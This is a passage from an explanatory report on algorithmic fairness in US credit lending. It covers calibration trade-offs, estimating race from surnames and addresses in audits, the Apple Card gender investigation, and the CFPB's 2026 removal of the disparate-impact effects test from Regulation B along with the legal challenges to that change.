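The 2025 version of *Credit Access in the United States* reports that two ways of testing credit scores give opposite answers about race. One test compares how people with the same score behaved later, and it shows that scores are too high for Black people as a group. The other compares the earlier scores of people who later behaved the same way. Among people who go on to pay their bills, it shows that Black people start out with lower scores than white people.

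Elzayn and Goldin show why both can be true. For any model that is calibrated overall and predicts a yes/no outcome,

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of defaulters − group's share of repayers).

Imbalance is the difference in scores between members of the two groups who have the same outcome. Both terms on the left are weighted by how many people they affect. For the 1,000 applicants with identical features, the right-hand side is 0.00840 under the blind model. All of it is miscalibration, because everyone has the same score and so there is no imbalance. Under the aware model, the right-hand side is 0.00837, and all of it is imbalance. Scores match each group's risk, but a man who will repay gets a score of 12% and a woman who will repay gets 8%.

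Fixing calibration without predicting much better thus mostly replaces one kind of unfairness with another. The aware model in the lending audit hardly improved the ranking of borrowers. Its better calibration would presumably have given Black borrowers who were going to repay higher risk scores than the blind model did.

### When a score is noisier for one group

A score can be calibrated within every group and still serve one of them badly. Suppose half the people in each of two groups default at 4% and half at 16%. The first group has detailed credit files, so the model can distinguish the two halves. The second has thin files, with few accounts or a short history, so the model predicts a 10% risk for everyone in it. Both groups' scores are calibrated, but with a cutoff of 9%, the lender approves half of the first group and nobody in the second. Adding group membership to the model would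 not change the scores, because both groups have the same average risk.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this problem among US mortgage applicants, using credit records for 50 million people. For rejected applicants, they looked at repayment of other debts, such as car loans. The AUC of a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others.

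They then tested whether the accuracy gap arose because the model ignored group membership. They trained a separate model for each group, and they also gave smaller groups more influence in a shared model. Neither change narrowed the gap much, whether they used traditional statistics or machine learning. About half of the gap came from differences in what the credit files contained: how many loans and years they covered, whether they recorded past defaults, and how varied the accounts were. In a simulated mortgage market, making the scores equally precise for all groups cut the difference in approval rates by about half.

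For both the online lender and the mortgage applicants, information about group membership hardly improved a model's ability to tell good borrowers from bad ones. At the online lender, it did correct the model's average risk estimates for Black borrowers and women. Among mortgage applicants, there may have been little to correct, since Blattner and Nelson found no evidence that scores were miscalibrated by race, according to Bakker and colleagues. People who apply for mortgages have better credit than the general population, which may explain the difference.

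A model that uses the protected attribute can correct an error that affects a whole group equally, but it cannot supply information missing from credit files. These gaps also tend to persist, because someone who cannot get a loan does not build the record that would make their next score more precise.

### The argument for an aware predictor

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that the common response of hiding race from a biased algorithm is misleading and can do harm. They say a preference for fairness should change how a decision-maker uses predictions, not how the predictions are made. In their college admissions example, including race in the algorithm made it possible to increase both fairness and efficiency.

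Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, set out the reasoning in full. They imagine a planner who chooses among applicants, can accept only so many, and wants to maximize

Σ ψₐ · θ(x, a) · t(x, a) · P(x, a).

Here θ is the expected outcome for people with features x in group a, such as how likely they are to repay, and t is the share of them that the planner accepts. The weight ψ is larger for a disadvantaged group if the planner cares more about its members' outcomes. The best policy is to accept people in order of ψ times θ, highest first, which sets a lower bar for the disadvantaged group. Concern for fairness affects only ψ, so it gives no reason to want a worse estimate of θ, and a planner who knows people's race can always ignore it.

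A planner who wants to lend to more of the women among the 1,000 applicants, but has only the blind score, must lend to everybody or to nobody. Lending to everybody loses $8,000. With an aware score, the planner can lend to the 300 women and make $6,000.

The logic is sound for this planner, but real lending may not meet its conditions. The most important condition is that recorded defaults accurately reflect failures to repay. For example, everyone with a certain set of features might have a 9% chance of failing to repay, but the lender sends Black borrowers' late accounts to collections sooner and so records 12% of those borrowers as defaulting. If 30% of the people with these features are Black, a blind model predicts 9.9% for everyone and an aware model predicts 12% for the Black applicants. With a cutoff of 10%, the blind model approves them all, while the aware model wrongly rejects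 every Black applicant.

Rambachan and colleagues allow for such errors. Their planner first predicts the recorded outcome, then adjusts the prediction using beliefs about how the records differ from the truth. In this example, the planner would subtract 3 points for Black applicants, which requires knowing their race. This works well if someone knows the size of the error and wants to correct it. But a lender that assumes its records are accurate does less harm with a blind model.

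Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, describe a health care algorithm whose score predicted patients' medical costs about equally well across racial groups. Black patients incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the score understated how much care Black patients needed. Checking the score against costs could not have revealed this error, because cost was the wrong outcome to use.

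It is uncertain how far credit records have this defect. Blattner and Nelson suspect that part of the accuracy gap they found comes from differences in how lenders report defaults. In the national data, the most common serious delinquencies among young adults were unpaid phone, television and utility bills, which may matter less to a mortgage lender than missed loan payments. But companies offer these services on standard terms, so Bakker and colleagues think it unlikely that worse terms for Black customers caused the difference in repayment. The lending audit is harder to dismiss because it measured how much borrowers repaid and found the same pattern among people paying the same interest rate.

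The planner must also know which outcome matters. Rambachan and colleagues assume that society agrees on this. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that most definitions of algorithmic bias reflect the decision-maker's interests, because they treat any departure from maximum profit as bias. The audit's test is open to this objection because it counts the lower return on loans to Black borrowers as an error in their favor. Someone concerned with the history of unequal access to credit might not want to correct it.

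Private lenders pursue their own interests, unlike a social planner. Rambachan and colleagues consider such firms, including some that discriminate, and conclude that regulators should let them use any characteristic that helps prediction, as long as they disclose their data, training methods and decision rules. But this result assumes that people with the same features have the same average outcome in every group. A blind model would already be calibrated under that assumption, so the result does not cover cases where an aware model would be most useful.

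The argument is for combining accurate predictions with a lower cutoff for the disadvantaged group. US law allows lenders neither. If it allowed only the accurate predictions, a profit-seeking lender would apply a single cutoff to the new scores. In the audit's simulation, this lowered Black applicants' approval rate by 3 points.

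## Testing for disparities when the attribute is not recorded

Testers need to know which applicants belong to a group to find out whether a blind model disadvantages women or misjudges a racial group's risk. Mortgage lenders have this information, but lenders that offer credit cards, car loans and personal loans are mostly not allowed to ask for it. They and their regulators therefore estimate it, usually from names and addresses. Errors in the estimates can make a disparity look larger or smaller than it is.

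### The Apple Card investigation

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019, and Goldman decided who got a card and how much they could borrow. That November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a community property state. She had the higher credit score, according to The Washington Post's *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (2019). A co-founder of Apple then reported a similar gap between his terms and his wife's.

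Goldman said it did not know applicants' gender or marital status (Fortune, 2019). Fortune's reporter had a limit of $20,000, while her husband, whose credit score was almost identical, got $7,500. The gap evidently favored the man in some couples and the woman in others. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) criticized Goldman for relying on ignorance of gender and called for audits of such algorithms' outputs.

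The New York State Department of Financial Services opened an investigation within days. Its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers who applied between the card's launch and the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. For each person who had complained to the department, Goldman could cite lawful reasons for its decision, such as income, debts or missed payments. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, because only one was named on the mortgage or one had several cards and the other had one.

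The department did criticize Goldman's customer service. Staff could not explain the decisions, and customers had to wait six months to appeal a credit limit. Goldman dropped the waiting period and raised both women's limits to match their husbands' within days of the complaints.

Comparing women and men with equivalent credit records can reveal covert use of sex, but it cannot show whether a model that excludes sex misjudges a group's risk. Suppose a card issuer sets a $20,000 limit for anyone named on a mortgage and a $5,000 limit for everyone else. If 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants are named on a mortgage, the average limit is $14,000 for men and $9,500 for women. A regression that adjusts for mortgages finds no gap between men and women, whether or not being named on a mortgage predicts repayment equally well for both.

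The New York State Department of Financial Services' finding is good evidence that Goldman did not treat women worse than men with similar records. But the department published no average limits or approval rates by sex, and no comparison of limits with later repayment, so the finding leaves open whether the model underestimated women's creditworthiness, as a later audit found at an online lender. The department also did not explain in its report how it determined applicants' sex, which Goldman said it did not know.

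### Estimating race from surname and address

To estimate race, US regulators have relied on BISG, the method that Upstart uses, which began in research on health care. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula. For a person with surname s who lives in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′),

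where the sum runs over all groups r′. The first term, P(r | s), is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, usually from census tables. The second, P(g | r), is the share of the group's whole population that lives in the area.

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are White, and her address is three times as common among Black residents as among White residents. The probability that she is Black is then

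0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.8 = 67%.

Her neighborhood could have more White residents than Black ones. In a country with five White residents for every Black resident, an area like hers would have five White residents for every three Black ones.

A newer version of the method adds first names. If the applicant's first name is twice as common among Black people as among White people, her probability of being Black rises from 67% to 80%. Both versions assume that names and addresses are independent within each group. Relatives who share a surname often live near each other, which breaks this assumption and causes the formula to count some information twice.

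The CFPB used BISG in a 2013 case against the auto lender Ally, which led to a $98 million penalty, and in later cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota. The cases were controversial, partly because some studies found that BISG exaggerated disparities. Republican staff of a House committee called the bureau's work "junk science" in 2015.

### Probabilities or the likeliest group

If an applicant has an estimated 67% probability of being Black and 33% of being White, an auditor can assign her to her most likely group and count her as Black. Auditors who do this often require a higher probability, such as 80%, and exclude anyone who doesn't reach it for any group. An auditor can instead use the probabilities as weights, so that she counts as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a White one.

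*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) works out when each method goes wrong. Its examples use two neighborhoods of 100 applicants each. The high-income neighborhood has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the low-income neighborhood has the reverse. The auditor knows these proportions but not anyone's group. The first two rows of the table are the paper's examples, and the other two apply the same arithmetic to different lending policies. Gaps are group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

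| Lender's approval rates | True gap | Gap using likeliest group | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income 100%, low income 0%, for both groups | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| High income: A 70%, B 80%. Low income: A 20%, B 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| High income: A 80%, B 60%. Low income: A 40%, B 20% | 36 | 48 | 19.2 |
| A 70%, B 50%, in both neighborhoods | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

In the first row, assigning people to their most likely group labels everyone in the high-income neighborhood as group A and everyone in the other neighborhood as group B. The 30 successful applicants from group B in the high-income neighborhood are then counted as group A approvals, and the 30 unsuccessful applicants from group A in the other neighborhood are counted as group B denials. The measured gap is therefore 100 points instead of 40. If the auditor required a probability of at least 80%, nobody would be assigned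 to a group, so the gap could not be measured.

The error from using weights has a single source. Let q be the probability that someone with a given surname and address belongs to group A, and let d be the difference between the groups' approval rates among people with that surname and address. A theorem in the same paper implies that, with enough data,

weighted gap = true gap − E[q(1 − q)d] / (P(A) · P(B)),

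where E is the average over all applicants. Weights give the right answer if applicants with the same surname and address have the same approval rate in both groups. If group B does worse than its neighbors, weights understate the gap. In the third row, the error is 0.21 × 0.2 / 0.25, or 16.8 points.

A blind model can easily produce this error, because Black applicants' credit records may differ from those of their White neighbors. When Chen and colleagues tested both methods on public mortgage data, using only location to estimate race, the likeliest-group method generally overstated disparities, by an amount that depended heavily on the threshold they set. Weighting tended to understate them. An auditor cannot assume that the true disparity lies between the two estimates, because both are too high in the table's second row and too low in the fourth.

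In later work summarized by Xin and colleagues, Kallus, Mao and Zhou instead calculated the range of disparities that fits the data, which can be very wide. In the fourth row, the auditor would see overall approval rates of 64% and 56% in the two neighborhoods. Those figures are compatible with group A being 68 points ahead or 52 points behind. Narrowing the range requires assumptions, or better information about who belongs to which group.

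### Estimated race in regressions

Audits often use regressions to adjust for legitimate differences between applicants, using estimated race in place of actual race. To see how this affects the results, Xin and colleagues linked the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters to average car insurance premiums for their ZIP code, age and sex. They then used each voter's surname, first name and address to assign the voter to the most likely racial group. Of the voters labeled Black, 74% were Black, but the method labeled only 65% of all Black voters as Black and 32% as White.

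Average premiums were $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for White voters using self-reported race, and $3.42 higher using estimated race. Mislabeling mixes the groups, which should shrink the gap. It would have fallen to $1.71 if the labeling errors had been unrelated to premiums within each group. After adjustment for age, sex and local economic conditions, the gap was $1.74 with self-reported race and $2.27 with estimated race. For Hispanic voters, estimated race slightly understated the unadjusted gap, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

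The errors depended on geography because the method is more likely to assign people to the group that predominates in their ZIP code. White voters whom it labels Black therefore tend to live in areas with many Black residents and face those areas' premiums. The premiums were quotes for a standard driver, so neighbors of the same age and sex had the same premium, whatever their race. This resembles the first row of the table, where the likeliest-group method greatly overstates the gap. Loan applicants from the same neighborhood differ much more, so the study does not show the size or even the direction of the error in lending. Earlier studies of loans, some using mortgage data, found errors in both directions.

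Kurbucz (2026) shows in *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* that a regression can sometimes recover the true gap between groups from each person's probability of belonging to them. Suppose some applicants have identical credit records. Half have an 80% probability of being Black and the other half 20%, and the lender approves 64% of the first half and 76% of the second. The probabilities differ by 0.6 and the approval rates by 12 percentage points, so the gap between Black and White applicants is 12/0.6 = 20 points. Assigning each person to the likeliest group would give a gap of 12 points, and weighting each person by the probabilities would give 7.2.

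With many kinds of credit record, the formula is

gap = E[(p − r)(Y − m)] / E[(p − r)²],

where p is a person's probability of belonging to the group, Y is the outcome, and r and m are the averages of p and Y among people with the same credit record.

This works only if surname and address are unrelated to approval once race and the credit record are accounted for. The first lender in the table fails this condition because its approvals depend on income, which depends on neighborhood. The formula gives an impossible gap of 250 percentage points (100/0.4) unless it adjusts for income. If it does adjust, it cannot estimate the gap, because everyone with the same income has the same probability of belonging to each group. A lender whose model uses ZIP code, or features closely tied to it, may have the same problem.

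The probabilities also have to be accurate for people with each kind of credit record. Suppose applicants are assigned either an 80% or a 20% probability of being Black, but the actual shares who are Black are 75% and 25%. A true gap of 20 points would then be estimated as 16.7. Kurbucz shows that such errors distort the estimate most when the probabilities vary little among people with the same record. If the other conditions hold, though, these errors cannot create a gap where none exists.

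### Equal results for estimated groups

A lender that finds a disparity might adjust its model until the estimated groups get equal results. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* that the real groups may still get unequal results.

Their counterexample can be restated with applicant counts. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each. The lender misplaces 200 members of the first group in the second and classifies everyone else correctly, so its estimated groups have 800 and 1,200 members. It approves the less risky half of each estimated group, 400 and 600 people. If all 200 misplaced people are in the riskier half of the second estimated group, all 600 approvals there go to real members of the second group. The lender therefore approves 40% of the first group and 60% of the second. The AIR is 1 for the estimated groups but 0.67 for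 the real ones.

The same proof shows that a model can give equal results when it receives people's actual groups but not when it receives estimated ones. Generali Lince and colleagues suspect that specialists already knew this informally, but they could not find a published proof. The size of the problem depends on which people the estimates put in the wrong group, so a lender cannot rule it out by checking overall accuracy.

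### Where lenders and regulators have recorded data

Mortgage lenders report data on applicants' race, so regulators can compare approval rates by race without estimating it. An auditor can also apply BISG to mortgage applicants who reported their race, measure how far the estimates are off and correct the probabilities, as Kurbucz suggests. The correction may not suit a credit card issuer, whose applicants include many people who would never apply for a mortgage. The public mortgage data also leaves out defaults, so auditors can use it to find unequal approval rates but not miscalibration.

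Other lenders can ask applicants to volunteer their race or sex for a self-test. Even a modest survey can help check estimates, but it measures disparities only roughly. If 2,000 applicants respond and 300 of them are Black, the margin of error for the difference in approval rates is about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a gap of 18 points but not one of 3. People who decline to answer may also differ from those who respond. Wang and colleagues note that people sometimes withhold their sex when applying for jobs in fields dominated by the other sex because they fear discrimination.

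Small-business lending data will eventually provide a third source, under section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law. The rule revised in May 2026 covers only lenders that make at least 1,000 eligible loans a year, up from 100, and excludes some types of loan, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. It also defines a small business as one with revenue of up to $1 million, down from $5 million. The bureau also cut the number of items that lenders must report, bringing the rule closer to the legal minimum, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Substantially Scales Back Section 1071 Small Business Lending Rule*.

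Lenders will start collecting data on January 1, 2028 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule*, 2026), and will send their first data to the CFPB in 2029 (Native American Financial Services Association, *CFPB Finalizes Narrowed Small-Business Lending Data Rule*, 2026). The data should allow direct comparisons among large lenders' business applicants. It will not help auditors examine smaller lenders and does not cover consumer credit such as the Apple Card.

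### The privacy argument

The case for not collecting protected attributes is that a lender cannot misuse or leak information it does not have. Applicants may also reasonably doubt a lender's promise to use their answers only for testing. France and many other European countries do not collect racial statistics, under a policy of race-blindness, according to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026).

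Leaving race off the form protects some people from a lender that would use it against them, but it also makes disparities harder to measure. Such a lender can still estimate race from names and addresses, but these estimates are much less reliable for individuals than self-reports are. In North Carolina, the method failed to identify 35% of Black voters. The usual objection, that the restrictions mainly hinder people who are looking for discrimination, is therefore only partly right.

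Estimation raises its own privacy concerns, since a lender can end up with a guess about each applicant's race that the applicant never agreed to and cannot correct. The title of the 2026 paper on gender points to a useful distinction between predicting an individual's gender and estimating gender to measure differences between groups. An auditor who uses probabilities never has to assign anyone to a group, and can delete the probabilities after calculating the results.

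Xin and colleagues recommend considering trusted third parties, which the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation has also explored. Such an organization would hold people's demographic data, link it to a company's decisions and return only the results for each group. A lender could then learn its AIR by race without learning any applicant's race. This protects applicants more than letting a lender's compliance staff hold the data and keeping it from the model developers, because the lender never has the data. But applicants would have to trust another organization with their data, and results for very small groups could still reveal something about individuals.

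## Disparate impact and its removal from Regulation B in 2026

An auditor who finds a disparity must still determine whether it is unlawful. Until July 2026, Regulation B included a rule called the effects test, under which a lender could comply with the regulation's ban on using protected attributes as inputs and still break the law because of its model's results. The CFPB has since removed the effects test but kept the ban. Disparate-impact claims remain possible against mortgage lenders and under some state laws, and two lawsuits seek to overturn the change.

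### From a power plant to credit scoring

The effects test came from employment law. Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had restricted black workers at one plant to the lowest-paid department. In 1955 it began to require a high-school diploma for jobs in the other departments. In 1965, on the day the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect, it added aptitude tests. Neither requirement mentioned race. But according to the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men and 12% of its black men had finished high school, so the diploma rule alone would have had an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of about 0.35.

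In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled for the workers without finding that the company meant to discriminate. Duke Power had not shown that the diploma and tests it required predicted who could do the jobs, and employees without diplomas were already doing them well. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court added that workers could defeat even a job-related test by showing that another test would serve the employer without the same racial effect.

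Congress expanded the Equal Credit Opportunity Act the following year. The Senate committee's report on the bill left courts and agencies "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named both cases as guides, as the CFPB recounts in its 2026 rule. The Act did not mention an effects test, but the Federal Reserve Board added one to Regulation B in 1977, in a footnote that cited only the legislative history. Later commentary warned lenders that applicants could use the test to challenge neutral factors in a credit scoring system. In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other federal agencies jointly endorsed disparate-impact claims under the Act, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which began the first lawsuit against the new rule.

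### The three steps

Under the old commentary on Regulation B, reproduced by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend the harm. The exception was a practice that served a business need that no less disparate practice could reasonably meet "as well". The burden of proof shifted from the applicant to the lender and then back to the applicant, an approach taken from employment discrimination cases.

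The lender's blind model in the earlier example approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 420 of 1,000 from another, for an AIR of 0.70. An applicant from the second group first had to show that the model had a disproportionate impact. The gap of 18 percentage points is about eight times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With only 50 applicants in each group, the same gap would be 1.8 standard errors, just short of the two that courts commonly look for.

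The applicant also had to identify the practice that caused the gap, which is difficult when a model combines hundreds of features. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets workers challenge an employer's whole decision process as one practice if they cannot separate its elements. The old commentary on Regulation B referred to that law's burdens of proof, so an applicant could have argued for treating a credit model the same way.

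The lender then had to show that the model met a business need, normally by predicting default. Proving that the model never received anyone's race did not help at this step. The commentary's example was a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit, which would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit. A model fitted to repayment records should usually pass. The defense would be weaker if the model overstated the second group's risk, or if one of its features widened the gap without improving the predictions.

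Even then, the applicant could win by identifying a less disparate alternative. Suppose 4% of the 1,020 people the lender approves default. A different blind model would also approve 1,020 people, 560 from the first group and 460 from the second, with the same 4% default rate and an AIR of 0.82. The lender doesn't need the wider gap, so its original model fails the effects test despite predicting well. Lenders call the alternative model a less discriminatory algorithm (LDA).

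The case is harder if 4.5% of the people approved by the alternative would default. If the lender earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default, its profit falls about 8%, from $61,200 to $56,100. The commentary gave no figure for how much a lender had to give up before an alternative stopped serving it "as well". Few applicants could have built such a model anyway, because they lacked the lender's data and code, so this step must have depended largely on regulators and lenders' own testing.

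### The new wording

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows. That July, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. The CFPB proposed its changes to Regulation B in November and received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. It published the final rule, unchanged from the proposal, on April 22, 2026, and the rule took effect on July 21.

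Section 1002.6(a) used to say that Congress intended an effects test to apply. The CFPB replaced that sentence with one stating that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies" in deciding whether a lender has discriminated.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* now covers neutral criteria only if they work as proxies for protected characteristics and are "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on that basis. The bureau also deleted a warning about neutral factors in scoring systems.

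The same AIR of 0.70 can therefore have different legal consequences before and after the change, depending on what lies behind it:

| Reason for the AIR of 0.70 | Under the effects test | Under Regulation B since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The features predict default and no alternative does as well with a smaller gap | Lawful | Lawful |
| One feature widens the gap but does not help predict default, and nobody noticed | Probably unlawful | Lawful |
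| The lender knows of an equally profitable model with an AIR of 0.82 but keeps the old one | Probably unlawful | Lawful, unless it kept the old one to disadvantage the group |
| A manager chose a feature in order to keep the group out | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The change matters most in the two middle rows, where a lender no longer has to justify a feature or look for a better model, at least under Regulation B. The last row describes the most serious kind of discrimination, but it is probably the hardest to prove from a model, because a feature chosen to exclude people can look exactly like one chosen to predict default.

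An AIR of 0.70 may still have some value as evidence of intent. Lenders asked the CFPB to state that statistical imbalances alone could not prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may continue to estimate applicants' race to check their own results, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule does not forbid these checks, but a lender now has less reason to run them and no new assurance that the findings will not be used against it.

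The word "advantaging" creates a different risk. Suppose a lender adds rent payments to its model both because they predict default and because they raise the second group's approval rate. A rejected applicant from the first group might argue that the lender chose the feature to advantage the second. The lender could reply that rent payments predict default in both groups and so are not a proxy for membership in either. The new commentary does not settle which argument is right.

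### What "on the basis of" means

The CFPB's main argument is that the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act refers to a lender's reasons and not to effects. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held that antidiscrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as the mindset of actors, provided this fits the law's purpose. Such wording appears in employment law, which forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status because of race, and in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and the other protected attributes, which the CFPB reads as a reference to the lender's reasons.

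It draws support from *Smith v. City of Jackson*, a 2005 case about age discrimination in employment. One provision of the law in that case includes the words "otherwise adversely affect", and another simply forbids discrimination because of age. A plurality of the Court found that the first provision covered disparate impact, and the justices who addressed the second agreed that it did not. The credit law looks more like the second provision.

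Opponents reply that "on the basis of" already had a broader meaning when Congress wrote the Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance points out that the Court had used the phrase in *Griggs* to describe barriers that "operate invidiously to discriminate on the basis of racial or other impermissible classification". This is weak evidence, because the Court was describing its conclusion, not interpreting those words, and it used "because of" in much the same way.

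*Inclusive Communities* gives opponents a better argument. Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgage lending, forbids discrimination in real estate transactions "because of" race and other characteristics. It is worded much like the credit law and has no language about effects, yet the Court held that it covers disparate impact. The bureau answers that section 805 also exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race, an exemption that would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit law has no such exemption. All of its exemptions, such as the one for scoring age, permit conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment.

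That distinction is reasonable but has little support. The CFPB notes that the Court gave almost no explanation for its reading of section 805(a), and that Congress added the appraiser exemption long after it wrote the rest of the section. A judge could accept the distinction or decide that two similar lending laws should be read the same way.

Opponents also cite a clause that requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a creditor's violation was intentional. They argue that some violations must therefore be unintentional. The bureau responds that the clause may only distinguish degrees of intent, such as purpose and recklessness. A simpler answer is that the clause also applies to the Act's other duties, such as giving reasons for a refusal, which a lender can breach by accident even if discrimination requires intent.

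### Legislative history and the courts

The legislative history supports the opponents more clearly than the text does. They cite the 1976 Senate report and a hearing on the original bill, when Congress was considering whether to define discrimination as making "any invidious distinction". A witness warned that "invidious" might require proof of intent, in contrast to the standard in *Griggs*, and the subcommittee dropped the definition. In 1995 and 1997, Congress also rejected bills that would have limited liability to intentional discrimination.

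Some supporters of the rule objected that the 1976 report cannot explain what the ban on credit discrimination meant, because Congress first passed the ban two years earlier. This objection is weak because Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976. The CFPB relies on the more basic point that Congress votes on the text of a law, not on committee reports, and that the Supreme Court has never found disparate-impact liability from legislative history alone. It gives the failed bills little weight because a legislature can decline to pass a bill for many reasons.

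Lower courts have leaned toward the opponents. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the Act allows disparate-impact claims, and two more have assumed so without deciding. Neither of the first two courts analyzed the Act's wording in detail. The Supreme Court vacated one of their decisions on other grounds. The other, from 1982, concerned a widow whose card American Express cancelled when her husband died. By comparison, nine appeals courts had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act by the time Congress amended it in 1988, which was one reason the Supreme Court allowed such claims under that law.

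The NCLC finds it hard to believe that regulators and judges misread the Act for 50 years under presidents of both parties. Their consistency is some evidence that they read it correctly, but less than it appears, since most of them relied on the same passages in the same two committee reports. The bureau probably has the stronger case on the text, and its opponents have the stronger case on what Congress intended, so the result may depend on how much weight a court gives each.

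### Costs and algorithms

The CFPB also argued that the effects test was expensive and could defeat its own purpose. It expects lenders to save money on testing models, documenting business needs and evaluating alternatives, and says they may experiment more with new data and automated underwriting. It had no data to estimate the savings. By analogy with other rules, it put the one-time cost of adjusting to the change at no more than $5,600 to $9,600 per lender.

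The bureau accepted that some consumers might be refused credit or pay more for it. It expected this harm to be limited because lenders must still comply with the Fair Housing Act and state laws, but it acknowledged that these laws also limit lenders' savings. Lenders save little unless they can stop testing for disparities, and stopping makes them less likely to find any.

Another objection to the effects test is that it pushes lenders to consider race. To avoid a lawsuit, a lender has to calculate its results by race and may change its policies because of them. The bureau believes this could lead to racial balancing and that it raises constitutional concerns. Opponents replied that the bureau had given no example of a lender engaging in racial balancing, and that credit is not a zero-sum contest like college admissions. They are right that approving one applicant does not generally require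 a lender to reject another, but changing models can still leave some applicants worse off. In the example, the alternative model approves 40 more people from the second group and 40 fewer from the first. Some people in the first group therefore lose loans because the lender preferred a model with a smaller racial gap, even though race is not an input.

Opponents consider the effects test especially important for automated lending, where intent is hard to prove. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that data used to predict outcomes can "bake in" earlier discrimination. The bureau replied that lenders remain liable if they use neutral policies as a pretext for discrimination, and that disparate-impact liability could discourage companies from using AI to expand credit.

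The reply does not fully answer the objection. An intent rule suits a loan officer, who may have a reason for turning someone away. A learning algorithm has no such reasons, so a court can look for intent only in the people who chose the data, features and model. If they made those choices without thinking about race, the rule does not prohibit the resulting racial gap, even if it is large and the lender could easily have narrowed it. The bureau regards this as the consequence of a choice Congress made in writing the Act.

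### The two lawsuits

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, D.C., on May 27, 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts the Act and that the bureau did not justify abandoning its earlier position. They also object to the 32-day comment period, which included Thanksgiving, and dispute the authority of the bureau's acting director, Russell Vought. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair-lending analysis to lenders and say they have already lost work because of the rule. Both companies have a financial interest in the outcome, but their account is an early sign that some lenders are testing less.

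The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the new rule applies while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law blog, Judge Beryl Howell has set a schedule for both sides to seek judgment without a trial, with the last brief due on January 12, 2027. The blog predicts an appeal and says the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the bureau.

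The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a separate suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as widening the legal battle over the rule. Like the earlier plaintiffs, they challenge the removal of the effects test, the changes to special purpose credit programs, and the narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. The National Consumer Law Center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs, according to the center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Because the cases are in two parts of the country, appeals courts could reach different conclusions, which would make Supreme Court review more likely.

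The NCLC notes that an applicant could bring a disparate-impact claim under the Act itself, without waiting for either case, and ask the court to reject the bureau's interpretation. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. But the Act protects lenders that comply in good faith with an official regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A lender that relied on the new wording could therefore escape liability for what it did before the ruling.

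### Mortgages

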